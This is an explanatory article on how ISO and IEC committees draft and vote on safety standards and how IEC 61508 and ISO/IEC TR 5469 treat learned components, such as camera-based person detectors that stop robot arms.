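# How standards committees write safety requirements for machine-learning components

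## What is a safety standard, and why is learned behaviour hard to write into one?

A safety standard is a published set of rules for designing, testing and running equipment so that it does not injure people. Makers of industrial robots, lifts and railway signals build to such standards, and inspectors check products against them. ISO/IEC (2021) explain in Part 2 of their *Directives*, the manual for drafting standards, that a standard becomes binding only through something else, such as a law or contract that refers to it.

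The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the main international standards for machine safety. Their committees wrote these standards for machines and software whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. Many newer machines contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules an engineer wrote. For example, a camera system might stop a robot arm when a person comes near. To build it, engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical settings, called weights, until the system's answers mostly match the labels. The engineers never specify what a person looks like. The system may work very well and still fail on a picture that nobody thought to collect.

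Committees have been working on this for some years. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a survey of the field, listed projects for road vehicles, aircraft and industry in general. The general project produced ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. India adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards published it as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### Who writes the documents

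The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one for each country. For each committee, a national body chooses to be a participating member (P-member), with a duty to vote and contribute to meetings, an observer, or neither. Part 1 of the *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026) provides for demoting a P-member that fails to vote and ignores a reminder.

Working groups draft the standards. P-members appoint the experts in these groups, but each expert acts in a personal capacity. National bodies give their countries' positions later, when a draft goes out for comment or a vote, and they are supposed to have consulted all the relevant interests at home by then.

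Both organisations cover some subjects, including information technology. Their joint committee for information technology has a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, which wrote TR 5469. Egawa and Mariani record that SC 42 worked on the report in liaison with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics.

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, has its own working groups and balloting rules and does not use this system of national delegations. One of its committees deals specifically with functional safety.

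### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC long kept separate supplements to their shared procedures. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that one common rulebook would replace them from 5 October this year. The rulebook keeps the familiar stages for developing a standard. The latest revision of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, illustrates these stages, although it went through them under earlier editions of the rules.

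An entirely new standard starts with a ballot on the proposal, normally lasting 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it, and at least four of those in favour must commit experts to the work (five if the committee has 17 or more P-members). A revision needs only a committee decision, unless it widens the standard's scope. Work on the new ISO 10218-1 began on 14 June 2017, according to *Robotics*, a page about the project from the German standards body DIN.

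The experts then write a working draft. The industrial safety group of ISO's robotics committee wrote the one for ISO 10218-1. The group can write as many drafts as it needs to agree on a text to show the committee.

That text becomes the committee draft, which national bodies have eight weeks by default, and at most 16, to comment on. The committee must respond to every comment, and it can circulate further drafts until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. This stage is the main opportunity to change the technical content. A chair can skip it, but ISO/IEC warn against doing so where it could compromise consensus or quality.

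The enquiry draft (a "DIS" in ISO, a "CDV" in IEC) then goes to all national bodies, including those with no seat on the committee, for a 12-week formal vote. ISO 10218-1 reached this stage in 2020. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), reached it in 2025. Its cover gives the voting period as 14 February to 9 May 2025, lists the committee draft and compilation of comments that it replaces, and carries a warning that the text may still change.

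An enquiry draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour, and
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. The quarter rule is easy to overlook, but it is often the stricter of the two. When only P-members vote, a draft needs three-quarters of the counted votes to pass. Suppose 24 P-members vote, 16 for and 8 against. The draft meets the two-thirds condition, but if nobody else votes, it fails because a third of all votes are negative. Eight more votes in favour, from countries outside the committee, would bring the negative share down to a quarter.

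A draft that passes without needing technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee may hold another enquiry vote or send out a final draft for a six-week vote, with the same two conditions and no further technical changes. ISO (2024) opened the final ballot on ISO 10218-1 on 7 October 2024, for eight weeks under the rules at the time. The finished standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), came out the following February, more than seven years after work began.

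ISO/IEC officially define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". It need not be unanimous. Only opposition from a significant section of the "concerned interests" counts, and the committee must have tried to take everyone's views into account and to settle conflicting arguments. In practice, the committee's leaders decide which interests count as "concerned" and whether an objection has enough support to be sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition gives no right of veto. Objectors can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it.

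### What the words in a standard mean

National bodies vote on exact wording, and a handful of small verbs do most of the work. In Part 2 of the *Directives*, ISO/IEC fix their meanings:

- "shall" marks a requirement, from which nobody may deviate and still claim to conform;
- "should" marks a recommendation;
- "may" gives permission;
- "can" states a possibility or a capability, and so asks nothing of anyone.

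The *Directives* reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as the natural law that all fish must maintain a balance of salt and water in their bodies. The IEEE's conventions, as given in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, are much the same, and rule out both "must" and "will" for mandatory requirements.

To claim conformity, a manufacturer must meet the requirement "the system shall stop the arm when a person enters the zone", but can ignore it if "shall" is replaced with "should". Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, a German newsletter on standards and workplace safety, urged committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and suggested that if it is not, dropping it may be more constructive.

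Normative text sets a document's scope and provisions, most importantly the requirements marked by "shall". Informative text only explains or gives background. Annexes can be either, so it matters which label a committee gives an annex about AI.

ISO and IEC also publish different kinds of document, and three of them matter most for learned components.

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish |
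|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical Specification | Yes | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour |
| Technical Report | No | Simple majority of P-member votes |

A Technical Specification is for subjects that are still developing, or on which the committee cannot yet reach the agreement needed for an International Standard. It must not conflict with an existing International Standard, though two Technical Specifications may compete with each other. A Technical Report only provides information, so it may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, or anything that implies it is normative.

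This last rule visibly affected the wording of TR 5469. One sentence reads, "Components containing AI technology are inspected for sources of data drift". This literally describes what people do, but it looks much more like a requirement in which "shall be" has been changed to "are". The document has many such sentences. An engineer can learn from them what the committee thought was good practice, but cannot claim conformity to them.

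### Functional safety, with one machine

A robot arm might move car doors from a rack to an assembly line while a laser scanner near the floor monitors the area around the arm. If a worker walks into that area, the scanner sends a signal and the arm stops.

IEC 61508, whose vocabulary TR 5469 reuses, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is the moving arm, and the hazardous event is a worker coming within reach while it moves. Engineers reduce the risk in a fixed order of preference. They first try to design the danger out, for instance with a lighter or slower arm, then add guards and protective devices, and lastly provide information for users. The scanner and its stop signal are protective devices. Together they carry out a safety function, which is a function that brings a machine into a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a particular hazardous event.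 This safety function is called a protective stop. The red emergency button carries out a different safety function.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety functions working correctly. It covers a scanner that fails to send its signal, but not a sharp edge on a robot arm, though both are safety problems.

IEC 61508 grades how dependable a safety function must be using four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target for dangerous failures. For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 allows an average of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For a function that rarely has to act, the target is the probability that it fails when called on. This is between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ at SIL 1 and between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. Machinery standards such as ISO 13849-1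 use performance levels (PLs), from a to e. PL d covers the same hourly band as SIL 2, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The upper limit of that band is an average of one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

The scanner can fail in two ways. The first is a random hardware failure, such as a relay contact welding shut after years of use. Nobody knows when this will happen to a given unit, but engineers know roughly how often it happens across thousands of units, and they can fit a second relay as a backup. The second is a systematic failure, which follows from a fault in design or process. For example, a programmer may have set the edge of the protected zone half a metre too close to the arm. Every copy of the scanner will then fail in the same circumstances, so adding a second scanner with the same software would not help, and the only cure is to change the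 design or the process.

Before programmable electronics, functional safety was mostly about random failures. Software does not wear out, so as it spread, the emphasis moved to systematic failures. The main defence against these is disciplined development, in which developers write down what the software has to do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and review and test the code.

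### What changes when the scanner is a trained camera system

If the camera system replaces the laser scanner, that defence has no specification to start from, only training pictures. An engineer has no individual statement, such as "detect a person who is kneeling", to trace to a part of the system, because whatever the system has learned about kneeling people is mixed with everything else in its weights. Egawa and Mariani reproduce the standard definition of an error, a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". When the system misses a person, the true value is obvious afterwards, but nobody wrote down a specified value, except in the very general sense that the system should find people.

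SC 42's TR 5469 describes two further difficulties. In conventional safety software, engineers usually keep the countermeasures for different risks separate so that they can test each one. They cannot do this in a trained system. If they add pictures of kneeling workers to fix one weakness, retraining may change how the system handles people in dark clothing. The second difficulty is that ordinary software testing relies on some correspondence between the structure of the problem and the structure of the program. Most learned components have no such correspondence, so many established test techniques become inefficient or stop working.

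Part 2 of the ISO/IEC *Directives* also requires that every requirement in a standard be objectively verifiable. It forbids phrases like "sufficiently strong" as subjective, and it forbids drafters to specify a product's reliability if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. "The camera system shall reliably detect persons" would be rejected as subjective. "The camera system shall miss fewer than one person in ten million hours" is precise, but could well take too long to verify.

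The *Directives* also prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design. A standard for tables should set tests of stability and strength and leave the number of legs to the maker. For the same reason, drafters should normally leave out the manufacturing process and specify tests of the final product. Pressure vessels are one exception, because it may be necessary to inspect how they were made. Training is similar. If nobody can establish from the finished weights that a system is safe, a committee can still write requirements on how the developer chose the data, labelled it and kept the test pictures apart from the training pictures. TR 5469 recognises both approaches and describes analysis of the finished model as generally harder. The weakness of setting requirements on the process is that, as TR 5469 acknowledges, training on a well-designed data set may still not produce the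 intended behaviour.

### Three meanings of "nondeterministic"

People often say that learned behaviour is hard to write into a standard because learned components are nondeterministic. The word "nondeterministic" covers three separate things, and a committee needs a different clause to address each.

Sometimes it means that the same input can give different outputs. A language model that picks each next word at random, according to probabilities it has computed, does this by design. It can also happen by accident. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer starts from the left, and 0.6 if it adds the last two numbers first. On parallel hardware the order can vary between runs. The differences are tiny, but a detector that reports a person whenever its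 score exceeds 0.5 may then give different answers for the same borderline picture. This variation is the easiest of the three to write a clause about. A committee could require that repeated runs on the same input, with the same software and hardware, agree within a stated tolerance, or that the machine stays safe under every output the component can produce. A laboratory can check the tolerance by running the same inputs many times.

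The word can also mean that the output is fixed but nobody can predict it in practice. The camera system's weights no longer change, so a given picture always produces the same answer. Then a worker crouches behind a sheet of reflective film, and the system fails to detect a person. Engineers can replay the picture and get the same miss every time, but they could not have listed it beforehand. A requirement for repeatable outputs would not prevent this miss, because the system already meets it. A useful clause has to address the range of situations the system may face. It might require the developer to define where the system will operate, to show that the test data cover every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis with its reasonable variations, and to check that small changes in the input do not upset the result. It might also require a supervision function, which separately checks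 or limits what the learned component may do, so that an unforeseen miss does not lead directly to an injury.

Unforeseen inputs can be ordinary. SC 42's examples are seasonal changes in the data and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. Engineers call both data drift, meaning that the model stays the same while its inputs become less like the training data.

Finally, "nondeterministic" can mean that the behaviour changes after release because the system goes on learning. Suppose the camera system adjusts its weights every night using the day's pictures. It may well improve, but in six months the version guarding the arm will not be the one the engineers tested. According to TR 5469, continuous improvement undermines the evidence of safety because the function gradually moves away from the tested behaviour. The natural clause is a change-control requirement that either the weights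 stay frozen or every update goes through a fresh assessment before it reaches the machine, with a way to detect an update that has failed. In TR 5469's example classification, learning during operation appears only at the usage level where the AI has no effect on a safety function.

The three problems can overlap. A developer who retrains a system to cope with drift is handling unforeseen inputs by changing the system's behaviour after release, and so needs both kinds of clause. Distinguishing the problems is still useful, because a manufacturer who says "our system is fully deterministic" has usually addressed only whether repeated runs give the same result.

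SC 42 mostly treated the unpredictability of AI systems as apparent rather than real. It wrote that "although their models are often deterministic, their output seem to be probabilistic", and attributed this to the size and constant change of the environments in which the systems work. Its chapter on testing likewise notes that outputs have a reputation for being unpredictable although the algorithm is deterministic. The list of testing problems in that chapter fits this view. The lack of a specification, the inseparable behaviours, the limits of test coverage and the apparent unpredictability all affect a system whose weights never change. The last item covers drift and updating, and no item covers run-to-run variation. That is reasonable for the image detectors behind many of the report's examples, but it fits less well with a component that samples its output, where the randomness is real.

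Failures caused by unforeseen inputs are also hard to classify as random or systematic. The miss behind the reflective film is systematic by definition, because it has a definite cause that only a change to the system will remove. But it looks random in the factory, since nobody knows when a worker will next crouch in the wrong place. TR 5469 describes this as a new type of uncertainty, beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments. It mentions the possibility of extending the statistics of hardware failure to cover this uncertainty, and calls that approach relatively novel.

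## Why did functional safety standards advise against AI?

For most of the 2010s, an engineer who wanted to put a learned component into a safety function had to work with standards for ordinary software. The most general was the second edition of IEC 61508-3, published in April 2010. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) wrote in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that most functional safety standards did not recommend machine learning for safety-critical systems. IEC 61508-3 advises against AI in only one row of one table, and that row has little to do with a learned component such as a camera system that stops a robot arm. The rest of the standard was a bigger obstacle because it depends on somebody having written down what the software should do.

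### How the 2010 edition controls systematic failure

Engineers can count relays that weld shut, but they generally cannot quantify the chance that a programmer has made a mistake. IEC acknowledged this in the introduction to the 2010 edition, but allowed developers who meet all the requirements to claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate, even though nobody has measured how much design faults contribute to that rate. IEC based these requirements on industry experience and judgement, so they largely reflect what had worked for programmers, and learned components had no comparable history in safety functions.

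Much of this experience is in tables. Annex A has ten of them, covering the stages from specifying the requirements to the final assessment, and Annex B gives more detail on some entries. Each row names a technique and grades it for each SIL:

- "highly recommended" (HR) means that a developer who leaves the technique out should explain why;
- "recommended" (R) is weaker, and according to Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university text, a developer can choose a similar technique without giving reasons;
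- a dash means no advice either way;
- "not recommended" (NR) means that a developer who uses the technique should explain why.

The binding requirement is only that developers use "appropriate" techniques in each phase. IEC warns that choosing techniques from its tables does not guarantee the required safety, so an assessor has to judge the whole selection.

Nearly all of this work starts from the written specification. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a checklist for assessors working to the 2010 edition. Assessors check that each software requirement has its own identifier and a link to the system requirement behind it, and that the validation plan lists the input signals, their values and the expected outputs. For the laser scanner, a requirement might read "send the stop signal within 80 milliseconds when an object comes nearer than 2 metres". A programmer can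 point to the code that does this, and a tester can check it by placing an object at 1.99 metres. Assessors also look for requirements that have been rewritten many times, which they treat as a sign of trouble, and developers would probably have to rewrite "detect a person" many times.

The expected rigour rises with the safety integrity level (SIL). The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces an informal scale from the standard. At SIL 1 and 2, testing based on judgement can be enough. SIL 3 requires objective acceptance criteria where available, such as measured test coverage. SIL 4 requires the highest rigour available, which can mean formal proof. A learned component therefore falls further short of the expected rigour as the SIL rises.

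### The rows on AI and dynamic reconfiguration

Table A.2 covers software architecture. IEC (1997) graded its two relevant rows as follows in a draft of the first edition, shown here with two other rows for comparison:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and diagnosis | – | R | HR | HR |
| Safety bag (an independent monitor) | – | R | R | R |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
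| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

The 2010 edition kept both rows, and Morikawa and Matsubara confirm that it still did not recommend AI for fault correction.

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Under the draft's wording, a developer who uses the technique should give the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The word "should" makes this a recommendation too, but a developer who needs the assessor's approval can hardly ignore it. The draft requires no justification at SIL 1.

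IEC also gave the grade "not recommended" to some ordinary choices. In Part 7 of the first edition, IEC (2000) gave it to plain C at SIL 3 and SIL 4. C with a restricted subset, a coding standard and static analysis tools was "highly recommended" at every SIL, so C programmers could see how to get a better grade. The standard had no equivalent entry for AI developers.

Part 7 also shows how narrow the AI row is. It describes AI-based systems that forecast and correct faults and support maintenance and supervision, all "in a very efficient way". Its references are a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which typically apply rules that people have written. To explain the objection, IEC refers readers to its advice on error-correcting codes, which is that safety systems should normally discard faulty data because a code can properly correct only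 some of the errors. IEC seems to have been worried about software that tries to repair a fault and carry on when it should stop. A camera system that recognises people does not do this, and no row of Table A.2 advises against it.

Dynamic reconfiguration mainly means moving software to working hardware after part of a computer fails. Morikawa and Matsubara combine the two rows and count repeated training as a form of dynamic reconfiguration that the standards prohibit. This fits poorly with IEC's description, at least for a system whose weights are fixed after release. It makes more sense for a robot that keeps learning at work, an example that TR 5469 later gave under the same row. *Railway Applications*, a standard for railway software, is broader and has a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in general.

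### Which techniques suit a neural network?

The developer of the camera system would therefore get past the AI row, only to run into trouble with many of the others.

The most serious problem is traceability, which breaks down once everything is mixed together in the weights. The 2010 tables recommend forward tracing and also backward tracing, from each part of the design to the requirement it serves. Backward tracing exposes functions that nobody asked for. If the camera system has ten million weights, nobody could match the purpose of any single weight to a requirement.

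Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run, and the 2010 tables list targets of 100% for statements and branches. Meeting these targets shows little about a neural network, because its program is mostly loops that multiply and add, and everything it has learned is in the weights. Running it on one picture of an empty floor may execute almost every line, so a tester could report nearly full coverage without ever showing the system a person.

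Coding rules, such as limits on pointers and recursion, make programs easier to check. Programmers can follow them in the software that runs a neural network, but the rules do not apply to its weights.

A developer could classify the weights as configuration data, which the 2010 edition allows for, but this would not solve the original problem. The 61508 Association has assessors check that such data come with permitted ranges and authorised combinations of values. Developers can specify these for an alarm threshold or a speed limit, but nobody knows which combinations of ten million weights are safe.

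Many techniques for conventional software also apply to machine learning. Developers can keep weights and training pictures under configuration management, as they do code. Response times may be easier to guarantee, because many image networks do the same number of calculations for every picture. Black-box tests involve only inputs and outputs, so testers can use them regardless of how the component was made.

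### Early attempts to close the gap

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted how many techniques in the safety standard for road vehicles carry over to machine learning. The standard's software part has similar tables, which grade techniques for each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. These tables have no grade for advising against a technique, and the 2011 edition they studied did not address machine learning.

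"An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" counts 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of which apply to individual units of software. It assumes that developers would use machine learning only inside such units and connect the units with ordinary code. It then sorts the 34 techniques by how well they suit a trained model. About 40% do not apply, such as a rule against using the same variable name more than once. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, because reviewers cannot read a network as they read code. Fault injection works directly, since a tester can break connections or change weights at random. The highly recommended techniques that carried over were mostly those for the lower automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), where less is at stake.

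The 40% figure does not measure how much safety is lost, because it counts a rule about variable names the same as a rule about testing, and some of the inapplicable rules guard against mistakes that only programmers make. Salay and colleagues blame the mismatch on a bias toward languages such as C and Java, a bias that also makes it hard to accept other mature styles of programming.

They made five recommendations for the standard:

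- State what each technique is for instead of prescribing its details. A rule on variable names could become a requirement to use accepted ways of making the implementation clearer.
- Relax the demand for a complete specification where a function cannot have one. Require partial specifications instead (for example, that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall), along with specifications for the training data and, at high ASILs, fault tolerance.
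- Discourage end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands.
- Require tools that look for faults peculiar to machine learning, such as bad training data.
- Widen the definition of a hazard to include harm without any malfunction, as when drivers lose skill because they rely on the automation.

The argument behind the second recommendation is the most important one for deciding whether standards should exclude AI. It is that people cannot fully define a category like "pedestrian" with rules alone and also need examples. If that is right, a complete specification for a pedestrian detector may be impossible in principle, and machine learning may be the only workable way to build the detector.

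Three years later, Morikawa and Matsubara looked for ways to bring learned components closer to the existing standards. They proposed five.

Their simplest proposal is a separate monitor that stops the system or substitutes a safe output. The monitor takes on the full SIL, and the learned component counts as unrelated to safety if the two are sufficiently independent.

Another approach is to run three or more differently designed networks side by side. This borrows from ISO 26262, which requires no further safety measures against three or more independent hardware faults happening at once. But the networks' failures may not be independent, because networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same crouching worker.

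A developer could also ask an assessor to judge the development process, with help from tools that explain a model's output. Morikawa and Matsubara rated four such tools against the activities that machine learning makes difficult, and no tool fully covered any activity.

The remaining proposals are to measure the rate of dangerous failures directly or to rely on a component's record in service. IEC's criteria for a service record, in Part 7, include an unchanged specification, at least a year of use and no safety-related failures. Retraining makes it hard to rely on a service record, because the record was built up with the old weights.

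Only the monitor fits easily within the standards' wording at the time, because it removes the learned component from the safety function.

The two papers disagree about boundary value analysis, in which testers concentrate on inputs near a limit. Salay and colleagues say it applies directly because it is a black-box method, while Morikawa and Matsubara say it cannot be applied to machine learning. Whether it applies probably depends on the input. A tester can vary the distance to a worker or the brightness of the light around a stated limit, but nobody can define the boundary between all possible pictures that show a person and those that don't.

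### What machinery standards offered

ISO's committee on machinery safety addressed machine learning in ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 Technical Report. The report explains how to consider machine learning when assessing a machine's risks under ISO 12100, the general standard on that subject. It covers only applications designed to act within specified limits, and it excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. A manufacturer could use the report when assessing the risks of a robot arm that has learned to pick up car doors, but not to justify an AI camera system that stops the arm.

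Manufacturers could use conventional devices such as light curtains to stop the arm. A light curtain sends a row of parallel beams from one post to another, and the machine stops when anything interrupts a beam. Its specification states the thickness of the smallest object it will detect, which a tester can check with a rod, so the specification doesn't need to define a person. The curtain stops the arm however well or badly the learned component plans the arm's movements, but it also stops the arm for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

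### Was exclusion the right policy?

The case for excluding AI was strong for a fenced machine in a factory. The 2010 edition lets developers claim a failure rate they have not measured if they follow methods with a good record. A developer who claimed such a rate for a neural network would have had almost no evidence for it, because the coding rules they followed do not govern the network's weights. A reliable alternative was available, and its occasional unnecessary stops were a minor drawback.

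Under the standard, developers also could not take the easiest way around the problem, which was to relabel the learned component as unrelated to safety. When software performs both safety and other functions, The 61508 Association has assessors treat all of it as safety-related unless the developer can show that the functions are adequately independent.

The case for advising against AI is much weaker where a light curtain cannot provide the protection needed. An automated car cannot stop for every object near the road, so it has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. If Salay and colleagues are right about specifications, developers have no older, safer method to return to when committees refuse to deal with learned components here. Developers used machine learning anyway, and automated driving already relied on it when Morikawa and Matsubara were writing. They referred to accidents caused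 by its misjudgments and called urgently for new safety methods.

These developers had very little guidance. Even where "not recommended" did apply, IEC asked for a rationale but did not explain what a good one would contain, and assessors had no agreed criteria for judging it. Two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same camera system, and each could cite the text in support.

Neither paper measured how many accidents the policy prevented or failed to prevent, so the policy has to be judged on its reasoning. Keeping learned components out was a sensible default when IEC drafted the first edition in the 1990s, and it remained so for most factory machines in 2010. It was a poor answer for developers with no conventional alternative, and by 2017 there were clear proposals for something better. In 2010, IEC described its framework as robust enough "to cater for future developments",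 but by the time TR 5469 came out in 2024, both rows were under review for a future edition.

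## How does ISO/IEC TR 5469 classify learned components?

TR 5469 classifies AI components by two criteria rather than grading AI as recommended or not recommended. The usage level, from A1 to D, reflects how closely the component bears on a safety function. The AI technology class, from I to III, reflects whether engineers know an adequate way to show that the component is safe enough. SC 42 presents the scheme only as an example, and it takes up just a few pages of the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, but much of the rest of the report refers back to it.

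### Usage levels and classes

The usage level depends on what the AI does and where it does it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make the function's decisions automatically | A network that decides when to stop a robot arm |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make those decisions | A network that checks a scanner for a dirty lens |
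| B1 | Used only in development, for a function with automated decisions | A tool that writes the code for the stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that plans the arm's movements |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer that counts finished doors |

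Some of the examples are debatable. SC 42 notes that the rating of a diagnostic function can change with its role. If the scanner is only safe when its lens is clean, a missed smear may be as dangerous as a missed person. The distinction between B1 and B2 is also unclear, because "automated decision-making of the function" could refer to the tool's decisions or the finished machine's.

The class depends on which methods are available:

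- Class I: engineers can develop and review the component using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III: existing standards do not suffice, and no known methods fill the gap.

Different elements of one system can be in different classes. A neural network runs on libraries of mathematical code, which SC 42 puts in Class I because programmers can review them like any other software. The trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III, though TR 5469 allows for treating some trained models as Class I. For example, a developer might fit a formula with two learned numbers to predict how far an arm travels after braking, and an engineer can check both numbers against the physics. An engineer can't check a model this way when it has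 too many parameters for anyone to understand.

A component's class can also change over time. A better method for verifying neural networks could move a network from Class III to Class II without any change to its weights.

SC 42 then combines the levels and classes in a table. At level D, existing standards are enough whatever the class, because the component cannot affect the safety function. At the other five levels, the class decides:

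- Class I components can follow existing standards.
- Class II components need an "appropriate set of requirements". Developers put this together from existing standards and from the methods that SC 42 reviews in later chapters. The entry is the same from A1 to C, so developers have to work out for themselves how much more a person detector needs than a motion planner.
- For Class III, SC 42 states that "no appropriate set of properties with related methods and techniques is known", as of the report's publication.

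A footnote to the table allows learning during operation only at level D, so at levels A1 to C all training takes place during development. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is less strict in its chapter on the properties of AI systems, according to which engineers consider systems that change their own behaviour "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C. A developer whose robot learns at work could cite that sentence to dispute the footnote's restriction.

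Some existing machines do not fit the scheme well. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a critique of TR 5469, describes NASA's experiments with neural networks in flight controls. After an airliner lost all its normal controls in 1989, NASA fitted a large transport aircraft with a system that turned the pilots' usual commands into differences in engine thrust. According to Ladkin, the system's neural network was trained beforehand and kept adapting in flight. The network steered the aircraft, so it can hardly be at level D, and the footnote excludes learning during operation at every other level.

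Ladkin also objects to SC 42's general picture of AI as stored knowledge that a program consults, for example to make a prediction. An adaptive controller instead issues commands and receives the results through its sensors. This objection is weaker because, as Ladkin acknowledges, the text gives prediction only as an example. SC 42 also notes that its diagram of an AI system omits feedback loops. The footnote is a more serious problem for adaptive control because redrawing the diagram would not fix it.

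### Classifying a robot cell

Suppose the factory with the door-carrying robot arm and the laser scanner adds a learned motion planner, which chooses the arm's path.

The scanner and its stop signal work without the planner, so the planner is not part of the safety function and cannot be A1 or A2. It runs in the finished machine, so it cannot be B1 or B2 either, which leaves C and D.

For level D, engineers must show that the planner has no effect on the stop. They could have the scanner cut power to the motors through separate wiring, so that the planner cannot delay or cancel the signal. They also need a conventional limit on the arm's speed, because an arm that moves too fast may reach the worker before it stops. SC 42 calls these measures "segregation and behaviour control".

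Even with both measures, the planner may still be at level C. SC 42's example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often a safety function has to act. Suppose the old planner dropped a door about once a year, and a worker stepped in to pick it up while the arm was still moving. The new planner drops ten a year. The frequency of dangerous events is roughly

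demand rate × probability that the stop fails when called on.

If the stop fails once in 1,000 demands, the cell goes from one failed stop every 1,000 years to one every 100. The scanner is as reliable as before, but the risk from failed stops is ten times greater. A large increase in demand could also move the stop from IEC 61508's targets for rarely used functions to its targets for failures per hour.

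Level C also covers components whose effect can be beneficial, such as a planner that lowers the demand rate by keeping the arm away from the walkway. SC 42 includes components that clearly provide extra risk reduction at this level, as long as their failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

Engineers who want level D could design the stop for the worst demand rate the planner could cause, such as a worker stepping in on every cycle. The planner's behaviour would then not affect the safety calculation. SC 42 does not discuss this argument, but it seems consistent with the definition.

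A planner trained by trial and error in simulation may well be Class III. The factory could use it at level D and let it keep learning at work, but level C would rule out that learning, and according to the table no adequate method exists for such a planner at that level. That is harsh for a machine with a working conventional stop, and it gives developers a strong incentive to argue for D.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, faced this choice with a system for refuelling ships. If hydrogen leaks, their AI estimates the leakage rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, then predicts where the gas will spread and how reliable each prediction is. Operators can act early on the forecast. A separate emergency shutdown, run by a conventional controller, closes the valves when the concentration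 reaches the lower flammability limit (4% in air).

Flehmig and colleagues rate the AI as level D because the shutdown is independent of it. But they designed the AI to help operators avoid shutdowns, which lowers the demand rate, and SC 42's own example puts that function at level C. The AI could also have the opposite effect, because operators who see a reassuring forecast may wait too long. SC 42 leaves the rating unclear, since elsewhere in TR 5469 it puts tools that show a human supervisor the possible outcomes of a decision at "Usage Level C or D". Flehmig and colleagues note that level D permits online updating, although they left it out of this design. If the AI is level C, they could not add online updating later without departing from TR 5469's scheme.

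The factory then replaces the scanner with cameras and a learned person detector. The detector decides when to stop the arm, so it is at level A1. ISO (2021) excluded this kind of component from its earlier report on machine learning in machinery.

Its class is less obvious. In Annex B of TR 5469, SC 42 works through a similar machine, a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network turns camera pictures into a depth image, which estimates the distance to each point in view. Conventional software turns the depth image into a three-dimensional scene and checks whether anything is too close. If so, it sends a protective stop to the motor. SC 42 rates the network and its depth image as level A1 and Class II, and leaves everything else to existing standards.

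The person detector's task is harder than the depth network's. An engineer can measure the distance to a box and compare it with the network's estimate, but nobody has a complete definition of what a person looks like, so the depth network's Class II rating doesn't automatically apply to the person detector. Annex B's other example, a camera network that recognises pedestrians for an automated car, is closer. SC 42 also puts this network in Class II, reasoning that engineers can still identify suitable methods, but the methods it lists cover only how to specify and label the data.

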